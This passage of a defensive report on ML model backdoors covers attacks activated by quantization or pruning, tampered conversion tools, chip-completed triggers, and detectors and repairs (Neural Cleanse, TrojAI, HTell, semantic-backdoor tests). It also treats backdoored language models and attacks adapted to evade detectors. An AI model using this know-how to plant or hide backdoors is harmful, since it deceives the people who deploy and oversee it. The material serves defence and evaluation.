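| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 92.6 / 24.4 | 92.3 / 99.6 | 86.2 / 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 86.5 / 12.8 | 86.4 / 12.8 | 83.9 / 90.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, AlexNet | 40.4 / 0.8 | 39.6 / 96.8 | 33.8 / 93.7 |
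| Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 41.6 / 0.6 | 40.2 / 97.9 | 12.4 / 99.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet18 | 56.9 / 1.3 | 56.3 / 99.1 | 52.8 / 99.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG16 | 41.7 / 0.8 | 40.8 / 73.4 | 33.4 / 98.7 |

The rates of 11% to 15% at full precision on CIFAR-10 probably don't indicate much of a backdoor. One picture in ten already belongs to the class the attacker chose, so a model that ignored the white square would score about 10%.

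In most rows, 8-bit compression activated the backdoor while lowering accuracy by about one point or less. VGG16 on CIFAR-10 was an exception whose backdoor stayed dormant at 8 bits and appeared only at 4. On Tiny-ImageNet, the 8-bit result for VGG16 varied so widely between runs that the backdoor probably stayed dormant in some of them. A user who checked the 8-bit version and later shipped a 4-bit one could therefore miss the backdoor as easily as a user who checked only the original.

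Accuracy fell much further at 4 bits, but a tester could not have identified the attack from that drop. Evans and Tanner also trained versions with an ordinary backdoor, active at every precision, and most of these lost about as much accuracy at 4 bits.

Evans and Tanner obtained similar results with two compression methods other than quantization. Pruning deletes the smallest weights, and low-rank approximation replaces a table of weights with a simpler one. When they deleted 5% of the weights in RoBERTa, a language model they had trained to answer questions about a passage, the attack success rate rose from 1% to almost 100%, while accuracy stayed at 76.3%. The attack was easier to notice in Phi-2, a larger language model, because accuracy fell from 90% to 64.5% when they deleted 20% of the weights.

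They also derive a condition under which compression cannot change an answer. Let $\gamma$ be the lead of the correct class's score over the next highest score, $\|\Delta\theta\|$ the total size of the change to the weights, and $L$ a measure of how strongly the scores respond to such a change. The answer can change only if

$$\gamma \leq \sqrt{2}\, L\, \|\Delta\theta\|$$

For one image and a ResNet18 network, $\gamma$ was 2.55 and $L$ was about 564. Deleting 10% of the weights gave a change of 0.0020, so the right-hand side was about 1.6, which is less than $\gamma$, and the answer was safe. Deleting 17% changed the answer.

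A user could calculate this for her own test photographs, but the result isn't guaranteed because $L$ is an estimate. Each calculation covers only one image, so to rule out a backdoor with a trigger, she would need to repeat it for triggered images, which she doesn't have.

### A tampered conversion tool

Even when the provider is honest, the deployed model can contain a backdoor if an attacker has tampered with the software that compresses it. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a tool, called QuRA. It works by choosing how weights are rounded, so that a weight of 0.26 can go up to 0.3 or down to 0.2. Nobody would notice this choice for one weight, but making it for millions of weights gives the tool considerable influence over the finished model.

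The user gives the tool a clean model and a small set of sample pictures, which many legitimate tools also require. Chen and colleagues assume that she tests the compressed model it returns before deploying it, so here the acceptance test covers the file she deploys.

At 4 bits, models from the tampered tool lost less than two points of accuracy compared with models from a standard tool. Attack success ranged from 78% to 100% across three network designs and three datasets. With one design, a vision transformer, the tampered tool gave higher accuracy on every dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet it scored 73.2% and the standard tool 67.5%, so a user choosing by accuracy would have picked the tampered tool.

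At 8 bits, the smaller step gives the attacker less freedom, and the test was more useful. The attack on ResNet-18 succeeded only 35% of the time with CIFAR-10. With Tiny-ImageNet it succeeded 95% of the time, but accuracy fell from 53.4% to 20.5%, a drop that any sensible threshold would have caught. The vision transformer remained vulnerable. On all three datasets, the attack succeeded more than 98% of the time, and accuracy was no more than half a point below the standard tool's.

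A user who still has the original model can compress it again with a trusted copy of the tool and compare the two results. If the tool is supposed to round every weight to the nearest value, any weight rounded the other way needs an explanation. The comparison is harder to interpret with tools that choose rounding directions to preserve accuracy, since two such tools can produce different files even if neither has been tampered with.

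### Hardware that completes the attack

*HAMLOCK* describes an attack in which the model file contains only part of the backdoor. A slight change to the weights makes one to three neurons respond unusually strongly to the trigger, without affecting the model's answer. A small circuit hidden in a custom chip monitors those neurons. When they respond this strongly, another circuit changes the model's output to the label the attacker wants.

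The researchers tested this on German traffic signs and other images. With one network design, the altered model scored 94.6% on ordinary traffic signs, against 94.7% for the original. Without the malicious circuits, the altered model gave the attacker's label to none of the signs with the trigger. With the circuits added, it gave that label to all of them and still scored 94.6% on ordinary signs. Across all the datasets and designs, the attack succeeded at most 0.6% of the time without the circuits and at least 93% with them.

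A user who tested the file on a workstation would find no triggered errors, even if she had the trigger, because the file alone doesn't produce them. Training the model herself would not help, since the chip's manufacturer can alter the weights while preparing the model for the hardware. She could test the finished device, but its accuracy would be normal. The researchers also tried two methods that look for triggered inputs using only a system's inputs and outputs, and neither did much better than guessing. The circuit could also stay inactive for months, in which case no test before deployment would reveal it.

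The attack requires a malicious chip designer or manufacturer, and its scope excludes ordinary processors and graphics chips. The researchers estimated from a detailed circuit design, not a manufactured chip, that the extra circuitry would take up at most 0.1% more area. The extra power was negligible in most cases but reached 3.4% in one. They acknowledge that nobody has reported widespread incidents of this kind in chips for neural networks. A camera maker that buys a standard processor from a large manufacturer has more pressing risks.

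### Detectors on compressed models

A detector, a program that examines a model for signs of tampering, can miss even an ordinary backdoor. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested five detectors on two classifiers with such backdoors, one for CIFAR-10 pictures and one for German traffic signs. At full precision, only Neural Cleanse, which searches for small patterns that push pictures into a particular class, found the backdoors. At 8 bits, none of the detectors found them, though the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time and accuracy was unchanged.

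The reason for the failure determines whether a user can avoid it. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that needs an unusually small pattern. In the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, the pattern size for the attacker's class was 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1. In the 8-bit model, it was 27.9 for every class. Pandey and Ye blame the compressed weights, which give the search no useful direction. The identical results for all ten classes suggest that the search had stopped working, not that compression had hidden the backdoor.

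Other results support this explanation. Pandey and Ye also made 4-bit versions in which they rounded the weights but kept ordinary arithmetic. Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in the 4-bit traffic-sign model, although its weights were much coarser than at 8 bits. It missed the one in the 4-bit CIFAR-10 model, whose accuracy had collapsed to 52.7%. Chen and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse detected most of the compressed models produced by their tampered tool, until they adapted the attack to evade it. A user searching a compressed model for a backdoor may therefore do better with a copy that has the rounded weights but runs in ordinary arithmetic.

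The evidence is thin because Pandey and Ye used one simple attack and one network design, and counted detections without measuring false alarms on models without backdoors. They advise users to run detectors before compression. That suits ordinary backdoors, which are already active at full precision, but a compression-activated backdoor is still dormant then, so there is little to detect. A user concerned about both kinds has to run detectors before and after compression.

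### Testing the model on the device

The camera maker can address most of these problems by repeating the acceptance test on the device itself, with the exact compressed and converted model that will ship. It can load its private photographs onto a camera and compare the model's labels with the correct ones. The statistical margin then applies to the model that customers will use. The test also covers the rest of the software, including preprocessing and thresholds, if the photographs go through the same steps as images from the lens.

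Testing the compressed model catches any error that the dataset exercises often enough. Dardini and colleagues say that such testing would have exposed the bad behaviour in all their experiments, and the inversion rates for translation support this. If a model inverts 85% of friend-foe terms, the chance that it gets three in a row right is $0.15^3$, or about 0.3%. Even at the 5.12% inversion rate that remained under an unexpected quantization method, 57 terms would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one inversion.

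The user has to include such terms in the first place, because BLEU scores on general text barely revealed the swap in the 4-bit version of M2M100. Dardini and colleagues found a similar problem with two small language models that they altered to summarise political texts with a more right-wing slant after compression. A separate classifier measured a shift of 0.22 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual benchmarks, multiple-choice questions on law and politics, measure knowledge rather than slant. The size of the shift is uncertain because the researchers had trained the full-precision versions on left-leaning text and the classifier is imperfect.

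A user who can't list every sensitive topic can compare the original and compressed models on the same inputs to see where they disagree. Dardini and colleagues suggest this approach but have not tested it as a detector. The comparison doesn't require labels, so the camera maker could use a million photographs from its own cars. Honest compression also causes some disagreements, so the camera maker would need to check whether they form a pattern, such as stop signs that repeatedly turn into speed-limit signs.

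Neither method finds behaviour that also needs a trigger. The 8-bit ResNet18 classifier in Evans and Tanner's experiment scored 92.3% on CIFAR-10, down from 92.6% before compression. On the camera, it would pass any accuracy threshold that allowed for the normal loss from compression, but the attack would still succeed on 99.6% of pictures with the white square.

The company also has to repeat the test whenever the deployed version changes. If it sells cameras with two different chips, it probably has two converted models to test, and a new version of the conversion tool can produce a third. A test before shipping can't show what a camera is running a year later. The company would need attestation to check that.

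### Removing a compression-activated backdoor

A user can also try to disrupt the backdoor without finding it. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, propose a correction called QVec that needs no retraining and no knowledge of the trigger. Let $W$ be the original weights and $Q(W)$ the compressed ones. The user calculates the change that compression makes, moves the original weights a little in the opposite direction, and compresses the result:

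$$\delta = Q(W) - W, \qquad W' = W - \alpha\delta, \qquad \text{deployed model} = Q(W')$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. With a step of 0.1 and $\alpha = 0.5$, a weight of 0.34 has $\delta = -0.04$, so it moves to 0.36 and then rounds to 0.4 instead of 0.3. A weight of 0.31 moves only to 0.315 and still rounds to 0.3. The correction therefore changes the rounded values of the weights that rounding would have moved furthest. A compression-activated backdoor depends on a particular pattern of rounding, which these changes disrupt.

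Yang and colleagues report that QVec reduced attack success to near zero on image classifiers at 8 and 4 bits while keeping clean accuracy high. They also report that it suppressed Egashira and colleagues' attacks on language models.

Choosing $\alpha$ is harder for a real user than for the researchers. The correction must be strong enough to remove the backdoor without reducing accuracy too much. The published procedure keeps the values of $\alpha$ that preserve accuracy, then picks the one with the lowest attack success rate. Measuring that rate requires triggered examples. A user without them can check only accuracy, which doesn't show whether the backdoor is gone. If no value preserves accuracy, the procedure uses the uncorrected model.

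QVec doesn't remove ordinary backdoors that are already active at full precision, and it doesn't protect a user whose conversion tool is malicious. It also assumes that the tool rounds in a fixed, predictable way, so it may not work with tools that round at random or choose rounding directions to preserve accuracy. The user also needs to read the compressed weights to calculate $\delta$. If the camera's chip comes with a closed converter that produces an encrypted file, the company can't apply the correction.

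## Tests that search for backdoors

The camera maker can also use a public dataset to search for backdoors. A detector can alter the photographs and record how much they must change before the classifier gives a different answer. This test uses the same photographs as the acceptance test but gives information about inputs outside the dataset. The cryptographic proofs describe backdoors that no feasible search would expose, but detectors find many of the simpler ones that researchers use in experiments.

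### Working backwards to the trigger

Suppose a backdoor makes the classifier label any sign with a certain sticker as a speed-limit sign. A sticker-sized change is then enough to give a stop sign that label, whereas without the backdoor much of the sign would have to be repainted. Trigger inversion looks for such shortcuts by searching for the smallest pattern that produces each label. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known early version.

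They describe a pattern with two lists of numbers. The mask $m$ gives each pixel a value from 0 to 1, and $\Delta$ gives the pattern's colours. Adding the pattern to a photograph $x$ produces

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $c$ is the colour channel. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, and a value of 1 replaces it completely.

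Write $A(x, m, \Delta)$ for the altered photograph. For each label $y_t$, the detector then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta} \; \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(y_t, F(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The first term is small when the classifier $F$ gives the altered photographs the label $y_t$. The second is the sum of the mask values, so it penalises large patterns. The detector adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the photographs.

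A public dataset can supply $X$, the set of clean photographs. Wang and colleagues used the training images but report that test images work about as well. The provider has seen the photographs, but that probably matters less here than in an acceptance test, because the detector doesn't count correct answers.

After repeating the search for every label, the detector compares the sizes of the patterns. If $s_t$ is the size for label $t$, its anomaly index is

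$$\frac{|s_t - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}, \qquad \text{MAD} = \text{median}\,|s_i - \text{median}(s)|$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The detector flags a label if its pattern is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

Suppose a classifier has seven labels with pattern sizes of 20, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 120. The median is 100. The distances from it are 80, 10, 5, 0, 5, 10 and 20, and their median is 10. The first label's index is $80/14.8$, or about 5.4, so the detector flags it. The second label's index is only 0.7.

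Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2. In the traffic-sign model, the recovered pattern was in the same corner as the real trigger and close to it in size (14.7, compared with 16 for the trigger). In one face-recognition model, the search found a working pattern of size 311 in a different place from the real trigger, whose size was 3,481. A detector can therefore find a shortcut without showing what the attacker's trigger looks like.

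The search takes longer when there are more labels. For one face classifier with 1,283 labels, it took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total, on a single graphics processor. Stopping unpromising searches early reduced this to 1.3 hours. At 14.6 seconds per label, searching a classifier of 43 sign types would take about ten minutes.

### Missed triggers and false alarms

This search assumes that the trigger works on every kind of input. An attacker could train the camera maker's classifier to react to a sticker on stop signs and ignore it on all other signs. A pattern that turns every sign into a speed-limit sign might then be no smaller than the patterns for other labels. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. To cover it, the detector has to search each pair of labels separately, which takes $43 \times 42 = 1{,}806$ searches instead of 43. The company could start with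 the mistake it fears most by running only the 42 searches for patterns that change stop signs into something else.

Reese and colleagues describe backdoors activated by a colour filter over the whole picture, such as a sepia tone, rather than by a small pattern. They also tested object detectors, which locate and name things in a picture, with triggers that made one object disappear from the output. In one example, the model found every zebra in the picture except the one with the trigger on it. A search for patterns that produce a wrong label would miss this backdoor because the model gives that zebra no label.

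According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse can also settle on a poor solution and miss the small patches it was designed to find. The paper reports the opposite error as well, in which the search found a pattern that worked almost perfectly as a trigger for a class that nobody had poisoned. For one image classifier, the recovered "trigger" looked like an aeroplane, and the classifier labelled pictures containing it as aeroplanes.

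The outlier rule adds false alarms of its own. If pattern sizes followed a normal distribution, an innocent label would fall more than two standard deviations below the centre about 2.3% of the time. For 43 independent labels, the chance of flagging at least one would be

$$1 - 0.977^{43} \approx 0.63$$

Real pattern sizes need not follow that distribution. The rule flagged no labels in Wang and colleagues' clean models, but in their backdoored face classifier with 1,283 labels, it flagged 23 untargeted labels along with the real target. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) found that a threshold of 2 sometimes produced very high false-positive rates. Wang and colleagues argue that the extra flags are still useful warnings, because those labels are easier to reach than the others. That is a fair argument for a user who wants a robust classifier, but the extra flags don't help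 a user find out whether the provider is malicious.

### Reading the weights

Weight analysis examines a model's weights without running the model on any photographs. The detector calculates summaries for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. A second classifier, trained on many models known to be clean or backdoored, learns which summaries tend to accompany a backdoor. The method is fast once this classifier is trained, but training it requires clean and backdoored models similar to the suspect one, and the camera maker has no reference models.

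One method that Reese and colleagues describe can work without such a collection. The final layer of a typical classifier has one row of weights for each label. A backdoored classifier must assign the target label both to that label's own signs and to every other sign that carries the sticker, so the label's row tends to accumulate large positive weights. The detector adds up each row and checks whether one total stands out, using a standard statistical test. The natural variation in the totals depends on the network design and the dataset, so a user with reference models can set a better threshold.

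Comparing whole networks is harder because neurons within a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network does. Two equivalent networks can therefore look very different when a detector compares them weight by weight. Sorting the weights before the comparison reduces this problem.

Detectors are usually judged by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Reese and colleagues report that sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one set of digit classifiers but lowered it from 1.0 to 0.80 for another set of image classifiers. The neurons in that second set may already have lined up, in which case sorting would only have discarded information.

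When two models come from the same original, their neurons correspond, so a user who knows which public model the provider started from can subtract its weights from the supplied ones and study the difference. Reese and colleagues say this makes backdoors significantly easier to detect. This comparison isn't possible if the provider trained the model from scratch or conceals where it came from.

### Hidden tests in the TrojAI programme

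The largest body of evidence on both approaches comes from TrojAI, the US intelligence programme behind the report by Reese and colleagues. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produced 19,264 models for it, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with up to nine billion weights.

For each round, NIST released some labelled models for research teams to develop their detectors on, and kept other models secret. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program. NIST ran it on the secret models, on a machine with no network connection, and returned the scores. The researchers could not examine the secret models, so their scores depended only on the program.

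Detectors estimated the probability that each model had a backdoor, and NIST at first scored them by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. If a detector gives a clean model a probability $p$ of being backdoored, the penalty is $-\ln(1-p)$, which is 0.9 for $p = 0.6$ and 4.6 for $p = 0.99$. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid large penalties, so NIST switched to AUC as the main score.

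One team's weight analysis produced these results:

| Type of model | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection, first round | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Malware detection, second round | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
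| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |

AUC measures how well a detector ranks many models, but the camera maker has one model and needs to know how likely it is to have a backdoor. Cross-entropy is more relevant because it measures how accurate the detector's probabilities are. A detector that always answered 50% would score $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. In the third malware round, the real detector scored worse than this, although its AUC shows that it ranked models better than chance. For object detection, it did only slightly better than a constant 50%.

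Weight analysis also became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. Reese and colleagues interpret this cautiously, because a larger model has more weights to summarise, so the detector needs more examples to learn from. They call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially for larger models, though it needs much more computation.

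The better trigger-inversion methods also came to rely on reference models. TopoTrigger, for example, searches for several different candidate triggers, favouring patterns that form a single connected shape. A classifier trained on reference models then uses the candidates' shapes and colours to decide whether the model has a backdoor. Accuracy improved by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of reference models. A user with only a public dataset can run the search but can't train the classifier.

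Even the scores on secret models could become too optimistic. Teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours and keep whatever raised their score, so a detector could adapt to models its makers had never seen. A company that reuses a private test set has the same problem. NIST kept a third set of models to measure this overfitting. It also reduced the number of example models over time, from 1,000 in the first image round to one clean and one backdoored model in some later rounds, to encourage methods that generalize. Methods still transferred poorly, and a technique that worked on images often failed on text.

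False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Some came from ordinary errors, since a classifier that often confuses two signs can look like one with a backdoor. Others came from adversarial examples, which can resemble triggers even in models without a backdoor. NIST tried to reduce both by making its models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, and left out models that missed its accuracy requirement. Teams still had to build filters to remove false alarms. Nobody prepares the models in a public repository this way, so a detector may raise more false alarms there than its TrojAI results suggest.

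Normally trained models also develop natural shortcuts, which makes this worse. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) used detectors modelled on known attacks to look for such shortcuts in 40 image models and 14 language models, all normally trained. As a control, a user could likewise run her detector on a few well-established models for the same task before she runs it on the suspect one.

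### Detectors that need no photographs

Some detectors need no sample data, which suits a repository that has to screen models for many tasks. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) presents one called HTell. It examines the prediction head, the last part of a classifier, which converts internal features into label scores. HTell feeds the head random numbers instead of features from a real picture. In a backdoored model, the responses tend to concentrate on the attacker's label, probably for much the same reason that the label's row of weights has a large total.

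HTell's developers tested it on more than 6,000 backdoored models, covering 21 types of attack, and over 700 clean ones. It detected 99.03% of the backdoored models and falsely flagged 2.11% of the clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) points out that edge devices have no resources to spare for slow detectors, but the camera maker can avoid this problem by running the search on a workstation before shipping.

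The second paper also warns that developers often evaluate detectors only on fixed combinations of dataset, model and attack. A much larger study, *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026), suggests that such evaluations can mislead. It tested data-free detectors on more than 30,000 models and found that existing methods failed on most of the pre-trained ones. Earlier evaluations had reported strong results but had rarely included pre-trained models. The study concludes that these detectors give a false sense of security.

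The researchers improved the existing methods, but serious weaknesses remained. They then built a new detector based on convergence speed, which is how quickly an optimisation process settles on an answer, and report that it outperformed the others. They also list unresolved problems and say that backdoor detection needs more work. The camera maker downloads pre-trained models, so it should give this result more weight than a high score from a detector's own developers. The camera maker also has a public dataset of sign photographs, so it need not rely on data-free methods alone.

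### Backdoors triggered by natural scenes

The trigger of a semantic backdoor is a natural kind of input that the model wouldn't normally receive, so there is no added pattern to find. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier of vehicles and animals that learned to label pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses. An attacker could also use a landmark, a style of clothing or a type of vegetation as the trigger.

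Berta and colleagues propose a test in which a consumer protection authority poses as an ordinary customer. The authority gives a provider a dataset and complete training instructions, including the network design, and asks for a trained model. It also trains its own small pool of models with the same data and instructions, half of them clean and half with semantic backdoors. It then checks whether the provider's model behaves like the clean ones.

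To compare two models, the authority gives both the same picture $x$ and compares their raw label scores, $z_1$ and $z_2$:

$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{\langle z_1, z_2 \rangle}{\|z_1\|\,\|z_2\|}$$

This is zero if the two lists of scores are proportional to each other. Berta and colleagues found that the standard deviation of $d(x)$ over many pictures was a reliable measure of the distance between two models. The suspect model's score is its median distance from the clean models in the pool. The authority uses the pool to choose a threshold and treats any model that scores above it as backdoored.

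An ordinary public test set can also supply the pictures for this comparison. Two models with the same accuracy can still divide their scores among the labels differently. In the experiments, the poisoned models were about as accurate as the clean ones, so an acceptance test based on accuracy would not have distinguished them.

Berta and colleagues measured detection with Youden's $J$, the share of backdoored models detected plus the share of clean models accepted, minus 1. Guessing gives 0 and perfect detection gives 1. Each value below comes from 14 clean and 14 backdoored models. In the columns marked "robust", the authority had asked for adversarial training, which makes a model resist small malicious changes to its inputs.

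| Method | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, robust | Imagenette, ordinary | Imagenette, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison on test pictures | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Comparison on generated pictures | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| K-Arm, a trigger-inversion detector | 0.36 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

K-Arm looks for small triggers, and these models had none. The new method separated the two groups perfectly when the authority requested robust models, but with only 14 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 19% at 95% confidence.

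Test pictures were less useful when the provider knew how the detector worked. Berta and colleagues trained poisoned models to imitate a clean model's scores on ordinary pictures, which are the scores a detector compares when it uses test pictures. On a mixed set of models that included these attacks, $J$ was 0.48 with test pictures and 0.72 with generated pictures. The generated pictures were designed to produce a label confidently while differing from normal examples of that label. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned models, the detector would be correct in 74% of cases using test pictures and 86% using generated ones.

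The method doesn't work for a model downloaded already trained, because the user has to know the training data and instructions. It also costs roughly 100 times as much as training one model. Berta and colleagues note that a careless provider who cuts training short could fail the test without having planted a backdoor, and that a provider who suspects a test can supply a clean model. A pass is therefore evidence only about how the provider handled that order, and the model another customer received could still have a backdoor.

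### Searching language models

Trigger inversion suits images because a program can change a pixel slightly and measure how the output changes. Since words can't be changed in such small steps, a detector can instead adjust embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model, but the result may not correspond to any actual word.

TrojAI's first test with large language models was too easy for a different reason. NIST had trained models to give a fixed response to phrases such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". When a prompt contained only "mercury", the model would complete the phrase, because those words had appeared together so often in its backdoor training data. A detector could look for such unusually predictable continuations without knowing the trigger.

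In the next round, NIST's backdoors no longer had a fixed response to search for. When the trigger was present, a model would answer the user's question correctly and then advertise an invented product, and it could write new advertisements to suit the question. The secret test set for this round contained 136 models, compared with 12 in the first.

A detector's success can also depend on how the attacker trained the backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues varied how intensively they trained models on poisoned examples. Existing detectors based on trigger inversion or trained classifiers did well on standard benchmarks, but much worse when the training was more aggressive or more conservative than usual. An attacker has no reason to use a benchmark's settings and needs little skill to change them.

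Reese and colleagues describe an attack on models that handle both pictures and text, in which the backdoor activates only if the picture contains one part of the trigger and the question contains the other. Searching only the pictures or only the text would not find this backdoor, so a TrojAI team developed a method that searches both at once.

### How many alarms are true

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Consider a hypothetical repository in which one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Suppose a detector finds 95% of backdoored models and falsely flags 5% of clean ones. For 100,000 models, the expected results are:

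| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

The share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 4{,}995} \approx 0.019$$

or about 2%. Clean models are so numerous that 5% of them far outnumber all the backdoored ones. With HTell's published rates instead, the share would rise to only about 4.5%.

For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.095%. By the rule of three, a developer would need to test more than 3,100 clean models without a false alarm to show at 95% confidence that the rate is that low, and HTell's benchmark had just over 700 clean models.

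The result depends heavily on the starting estimate of how common backdoors are. If one model in ten from a certain kind of account had a backdoor, 68% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A second detector can help, but only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. For example, a natural shortcut in a model without a backdoor could set off both.

In the hypothetical repository, an alarm raises the probability of a backdoor from 0.1% to about 2%. That may be enough for the camera maker to reject a free download, since it can easily choose another classifier, but it is far too little to justify accusing the provider. The camera maker could investigate further by adding the recovered pattern to photographs not used in the search and running the same search on an established classifier. If both classifiers have a similar weakness, the pattern is poor evidence of tampering.

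Only five of the 94,910 models that pass have a backdoor, or about one in 19,000. But this calculation assumes that the detector finds 95% of the backdoors attackers actually use. If an attacker has designed a backdoor to evade this detector, the model will pass and the user will learn almost nothing from the result. The same is true if compression has stopped the detector from working.

### Repairing a suspect model

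A user can't always replace a flagged model. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who has an uncommon task and no access to the original training data. Such a user may try to repair the model instead.

The simplest repair is further training on clean examples, but a backdoor can partly survive this, as it did in the Swedish sign classifier. Another repair, pruning, removes neurons that contribute little on ordinary inputs, because some of them may serve only the backdoor. Pruning can damage the model, as happened when Wang and colleagues applied an earlier pruning method to their traffic-sign classifier and its accuracy fell rapidly.

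A recovered trigger allows a more precise repair. Wang and colleagues found that 1% of the neurons in a late layer were enough to activate the backdoor. In the traffic-sign model, these neurons' average activity was about 43 on clean pictures, 270 with the recovered trigger and 304 with the real one. A user can therefore use the recovered trigger to find neurons to prune. Alternatively, she can add it to correctly labelled training pictures and train the model to ignore it.

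The recovered trigger wasn't always a good substitute for the real one. In the face model where the recovered trigger was much smaller, it raised the neurons' activity from 2.1 to 8.1, while the real trigger raised it to 17.1. A repair that stops the recovered trigger might leave part of the backdoor working, and the user couldn't check because she doesn't have the real trigger.

NIST did have the real triggers when it tested repair methods for TrojAI. It scored them with a measure called fidelity:

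$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair reduces ASR from 100% to 40% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$. For language models, NIST replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

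In the language-model results that Reese and colleagues show, the best entry had a fidelity of about 0.52, where a perfect repair would score 1. The two lowest entries left the models with MMLU scores of about 25% and 23%, roughly what guessing scores on four-option questions, so those repairs had destroyed the models' abilities as well as any backdoor.

Repairing every model as a precaution usually reduces accuracy and has no benefit if the model is clean. Reese and colleagues conclude that repair can reduce the threat, but that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is still an unsolved scientific problem. After a repair, the camera maker would need to repeat its accuracy test and its search for triggers, and still couldn't be certain that the backdoor was gone.

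## What is known about shared and deployed models

Researchers built the backdoored models in all the experiments described so far. To judge its chances of downloading one, the camera maker needs evidence about models that people share and use. There is good evidence that some repositories contain malware and that few users check where a model came from, but much less evidence about backdoors in the weights.

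### The Caffe Model Zoo in 2017

Gu and colleagues also studied how people obtained pre-trained models by examining the Caffe Model Zoo, which hosted 39 models and was then the most popular source. Each entry typically linked to a page giving the model's name, its download address and a hash, which is a short string calculated from a file. Changing the file almost certainly changes the hash, so a user can detect changes by comparing the downloaded file's hash with the published one.

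Of the linked pages, 22 gave no hash. On another, for the Network in Network model, the hash did not match the file. That page had 49 stars and 24 comments, but no commenter mentioned the mismatch. The page's author had updated the hash once, but neither the old hash nor the new one matched. Gu and colleagues guessed that the author had replaced the file and forgotten to update the hash again. The mismatch is therefore poor evidence of tampering, but it suggests that users would have been slow to notice tampering. Caffe's download script checked hashes, but people who downloaded a file manually could skip the check.

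A matching hash would not have ruled out a backdoor either, because an attacker could edit the Zoo's wiki to add a backdoored model along with its correct hash. Third-party scripts also converted the Zoo's models for use in other software, including Apple's Core ML, so a backdoored model could have reached developers who never used Caffe.

### Signatures and documentation on Hugging Face

Hugging Face now dominates model sharing, with more than two million models. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 repositories there (0.21%). A commit is a recorded change to a repository, and a signature lets others check who made it. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys at the time, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own display of whether a signature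 was valid. Both findings are several years old, and practice may have improved.

Some model file formats can carry executable code. Hugging Face developed safetensors in 2022 as a safer alternative. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models, reports that 6.6% of those released with weights used safetensors. This figure counts models, not downloads, so it doesn't show how often users open files in the older formats.

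Most users learn about a model from its model card, a description that the provider writes and that an impostor can copy, even if it is a good one. *Learning From the Best* (2026) compared popular and unpopular models in a sample of 66,909. The median card had 451 words for the most downloaded models and about 230 to 240 words for unpopular ones. The study recommends that a compressed model's card name the original model and the quantization method, which a user would need to repeat the compression.

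### How developers choose and check models

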